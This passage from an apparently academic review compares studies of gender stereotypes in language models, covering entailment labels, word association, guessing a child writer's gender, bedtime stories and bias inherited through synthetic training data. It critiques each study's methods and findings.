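In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.1 pairs of this type. The premise named an occupation held mostly by men or mostly by women, and the hypothesis was about a man. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label.

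| Occupation in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 58.9 | 6.3 | 34.8 |
| Mostly women | 36.0 | 6.3 | 57.7 |

When the occupation changed from a male one to a female one, about 23% of the answers moved from entailment to contradiction, as a stereotype would predict. The low rate of neutral answers is more puzzling. Sun and colleagues say they followed Anantaprayoon and colleagues' design, in which neutral is always correct, but they also list the correct labels as evenly divided among entailment, contradiction and neutral. We can't tell how many of GPT-5.1's answers were wrong without knowing how they built the pairs.

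Another, harder test combines the gender cue with four others that push a model toward "entailment", such as a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 got 88% right when three of the five cues were present and 57% when all five were. Any of the cues could have caused this drop, so it doesn't measure gender bias.

Some of the answers that Sun and colleagues mark as correct are also debatable. In their neutral examples, the premise is that a person with a unisex name has a job and does something, and the hypothesis is that "he" might do it. They label these pairs neutral because the person might be a woman. But most readers would assume "he" refers to the person just mentioned, so "entailment" is a reasonable answer.

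A model can also fail because of a small change in wording. Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, call this *brittleness* and give an example about race. The premise describes the wealth gap between Black and white Americans. The two hypotheses are that white people live in clean and stable households and that Black people do. A model labeled both as contradictions. Both answers are wrong, but the model treated the two groups alike, so its error probably wasn't due to bias.

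Baldini and colleagues started with an existing set of pairs on which four NLI models averaged about 95% accuracy. They had BERT suggest replacement words for the hypotheses, then kept the new versions that at least one of three models got wrong. After checking these by hand and adding a matching sentence about the other group, they had 12,860 pairs, on which average accuracy was 57.5%.

Accuracy was bound to fall because the researchers had removed the easy items. ALBERT provides better evidence, since they didn't use it to choose the items and it still got only 69% right. On the gender items, ALBERT scored 14.8 for errors that fit a stereotype and 12.5 for errors that went against one. RoBERTa, another of the four models, made more errors against the stereotype than in line with it. Counting every error as bias would have greatly overstated the bias.

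Matched premises guard against the same mistake in the word lists.

### Sorting words between two groups

Psychologists often measure associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They used the model's choices instead of reaction times, which mean little for a model.

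The prompt gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels after each. The labels might be "girl" and "boy" or "Julia" and "Ben". For the stereotype about gender and science, half the words are sciences and half are humanities. The score is:

bias = (share of the girl's words that are humanities) + (share of the boy's words that are sciences) − 1

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to a girl and seven to a boy. The girl got English, humanities, music, arts and literature, plus biology and chemistry. The boy got physics, astronomy, engineering, math and geology, plus philosophy and history. The first five subjects in each list fit the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

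Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using more than 33,000 prompts. On average, the models showed 19 of the 21. All eight associated science with boys. They also tended to associate women with the home and with words for powerlessness. Larger models generally had stronger associations.

These results differ sharply from the answers to more direct questions. In a standard test where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. The word association test doesn't give models the option to decline, and no model refused to do it. A model with only a slight preference can get a high score because it has to assign words like "physics" to a gender.

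To find out whether the associations matter, Bai and colleagues also gave the models decisions to make. In one, a model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Most of the models tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. The models' decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word choices.

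The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 made more biased decisions when its word choices were more biased. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. If the chance was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at 1.

That link is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. After assigning "wedding" to Julia, it may simply have made a decision consistent with that choice. The decisions also used much the same words as the association test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge could make the link stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The bias shrank when they asked GPT-4 about one person at a time. When they asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time.

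Both this study and the word-list study tested GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model. Llama 2 linked science with boys in the association test, although its entailment list for "woman" included "scientist". The two results probably don't really conflict, since the captions in the word-list study may have prompted "scientist" and the association test has no captions.

The association test can't fill the gap in the lists for boys and girls because its male words include "boy" alongside "man", "uncle" and "grandpa". Bai and colleagues left a comparison of "man" with "boy" for later work.

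### Guessing whether a girl or a boy wrote a sentence

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models that companies had released between April 2025 and June 2026. They used 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes. One pair contrasts "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" with a similar sentence about a Superman action figure. They gave each sentence to each model ten times, in a fresh chat each time, and asked the model to imagine a writer and give a name, age and gender.

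The score is the average distance from the stereotyped answer. When the question is who wrote about the doll, the score is 0 if a model's answer is always a girl and 1 if it is always a boy. An answer of "non-binary" counts as 0.5.

| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
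| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Bolzoni and Capraro focus on the difference between the two columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 were more likely to pair a girl with an action figure than a boy with a doll. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did the opposite, and the other five models showed no significant difference.

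For studying stereotypes, the size of the numbers matters more than the difference between columns. All of the numbers are below 0.4, so every model mostly gave the stereotyped answer for both kinds of sentence. GPT-5.5's columns are almost the same because it followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both girls and boys.

Three of the 20 pairs state the writer's gender, as in "I am a clever girl", and serve as a check. A model that reads them correctly scores 0 on them, which lowers its average. But even if Mistral Small 4 got all three right, its score for the other masculine sentences would be only about 0.46.

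It's debatable whether the stereotyped answer is wrong here. More girls than boys play with dolls, so "girl" is a sensible guess when the prompt requires a gender. But a model that always answers "girl" leaves out the boys who play with dolls.

In a second experiment, the same models rated whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.5 and 7.0. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot rejected everything, and DeepSeek accepted everything, so none of those three showed a gender difference.

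These answers concern who deserves protection, which the word lists don't measure, but they show that a model can treat women and men very differently in one task and equally in another. GPT-5.5 had one of the smallest differences in the first experiment and the largest or nearly the largest in the second. Some refusals also depended on gender. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man.

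### Stories for daughters and sons

Story generation is the test most like the NLI probe, because the model again writes freely and researchers count the words. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified the storyteller's role, such as a grandmother or an uncle, the country the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They used every combination of role and country for both daughters and sons, so the prompts work like matched premises. They kept 62,873 stories.

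They counted words from published lists, including one for *agency* (pursuing goals and taking charge) and one for *communion* (warmth and relationships). The last column adjusts for differences between models, storytellers and countries.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
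| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

Fifteen models produced enough usable stories to compare. In all of them, the balance between agency and communion leaned toward agency for sons, and the result was statistically significant in 14.

The differences are consistent but small. In 200 words, a son's story averages about 0.5 more agency words and 0.7 fewer communion words than a daughter's. No parent would notice this in one story, but it could matter over hundreds. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not study the effect on children.

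Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories. Their ratings of warmth correlated fairly well with the communion counts (0.67), but the correlation for agency was only 0.25, too low to rule out chance. So there is reasonable evidence that stories for daughters are warmer, but the extra agency words in stories for sons may not mean that the hero does more. The same doubt applies to any NLI study that groups words into categories without having people read the sentences.

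A language model that judged the same pairs agreed only weakly with the people, so researchers may not be able to rely on a model to sort their word lists.

Other studies didn't specify a gender and measured which gender the models wrote about. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 children's stories from five models. When the prompt specified no character traits, four of the five models wrote mostly about males, and about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Adding a trait associated with women, such as empathy, lowered this share to about 61% on average, while adding traits associated with men raised it.

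By contrast, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in various occupations, and women were overrepresented. Both studies tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Developers may have trained their models to portray women in jobs, without that training carrying over to stories about other subjects, such as a lost kitten.

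Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found support for the first part of that explanation. They compared copies of OLMo 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Each copy wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't give the workers' gender. Compared with the model before chat training, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of chat training and 3.1 times as high after the last. But the model still matched women and men to much the same occupations as before.

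A model can therefore write about more women and still keep its stereotypes. We can learn little about bias from the number of women in replies to the NLI probe, so we need to look at which words accompany them.

### What each test holds fixed

The tests differ in what the researcher decides and what is left to the model:

| Test | Fixed by the researcher | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| NLI probe | caption and label | a whole sentence |
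| Label prediction | both sentences | one of three labels |
| Word association | the words and the two groups | which group gets each word |
| Girl or boy writer | the sentence | the writer's name, age and gender |
| Bedtime stories | the child's gender, storyteller and country | a whole story |

The tests also run in different directions. The NLI probe and the bedtime stories start with a gender and examine what the model adds. Label prediction and the sentences about toys start with an occupation or a toy and examine which gender the model pairs with it. Results from the two directions can differ without being inconsistent. For example, a model might always treat a nurse as female but never mention nursing in response to a caption about a woman, because most nurses are women but most women aren't nurses.

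Despite these differences, the results agree on some broad themes. Models associate women and girls with warmth, care and the home, which fits the babies and baking in Proebsting and Poliak's main lists, and they associate men and boys with science, management and assertiveness. The lists also contain evidence linking "men" to manual work. The other tests found nothing closely similar, except that GPT-5.1's labels followed the usual gender of an occupation.

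The tests give different estimates of how strong the stereotypes are, and much of the difference comes from their formats. The word association test forces a choice and finds large effects, while the bedtime stories allow any words and show small ones. Prompt wording can also shift the results of any of these tests. Ranking models by scores from different tests would therefore be a mistake.

No one seems to have run the NLI probe and the other tests on the same set of current models. That comparison would show whether models that write more stereotyped sentences for the probe also make more stereotyped choices on the other tests. It would need a good number of models, because with only ten, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

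### Do the stereotypes reach models trained on the text?

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If that text is stereotyped, the new models may learn the stereotypes and pass them on. This risk is the main practical reason to worry about the word lists, but nobody seems to have trained a model on Proebsting and Poliak's sentences and then measured its gender bias. The closest experiments used short professional biographies.

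Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on real biographies mixed with biographies the model had written. The share of model-written text ranged from 0% to 50%. Adding this text made the model better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also raised the salaries the model recommended for both men and women, but more for men.

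Li and colleagues deliberately made most of the model-written biographies biased by prompting for particular stereotypes, so the results show what could happen with bad data rather than what usually happens. They also tried a neutral prompt that didn't mention gender. The text from this prompt led to the largest disparities when the task was recommending candidates for jobs, possibly because it didn't contain equal numbers of women and men.

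Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, without asking the model for stereotypes. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process five times. In the *seeded* version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the *few-shot* version, it was given three real examples and wrote whole biographies.

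After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table is based on how much the model's accuracy differed between women and men in the same profession. The general knowledge score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

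| Round | Gender gap, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | General knowledge, seeded | General knowledge, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 32.1 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's other abilities seriously decline. The first round supports this. The gap widened in both versions while general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the wider gap.

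The results from later rounds are less clear. In the few-shot version, the gap fell almost to its starting level. By then the model was scoring near chance on the general knowledge exam and had become worse at identifying professions, so the smaller gap may only reflect lower accuracy for everyone. The study also measured how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, and this rate went up and down with no steady trend.

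Training on human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so some of the later increase may come from further training on biographies of any kind. A model with half a billion parameters that trains only on its own writing also differs greatly from a large model whose developers mix and filter data from many sources.

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) gives evidence that gender bias doesn't always grow when a model repeatedly generates new text from earlier generated text. The bias rose by 36% when the starting text had little of it and fell by 26% when the starting text was heavily biased. In both cases it moved toward the model's usual level.

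If that holds more widely, replacing human text with model-written text makes a dataset more stereotyped only if the model is more stereotyped than the people it replaces. For NLI, the existing word lists aren't enough to tell whether it is.

Word counts in the training data don't always predict a model's behavior, either. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that an earlier OLMo model, before chat training, largely mirrored the gender patterns in its training data, with too few women in most occupations. Chat training then changed the pattern. In OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female words than male ones in the data for the first stage of chat training, and most of the occupations they checked appeared there mainly with men. Yet the model wrote about women far more often after that stage.

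Proebsting and Poliak's sentences would suit a direct test, since they have human and model-written hypotheses for the same captions. A researcher could train copies of one small model on three sets:

- the crowdworkers' sentences
- GPT-4's sentences
- GPT-4's sentences plus a copy of each pair with the genders exchanged in both premise and hypothesis, so that the label stays correct

Each copy would then label sentence pairs such as the one about the nurse and the woman playing tennis. If the copy trained on GPT-4's sentences made more stereotyped errors than the one trained on the crowdworkers' sentences, and adding the exchanged pairs removed the difference, the stereotypes in GPT-4's text would be the likely cause. If all three copies made the same errors, the stereotypes probably came from the small model's earlier training. The researcher should repeat the training several times with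 different random starting points, because even two runs on identical data can differ.
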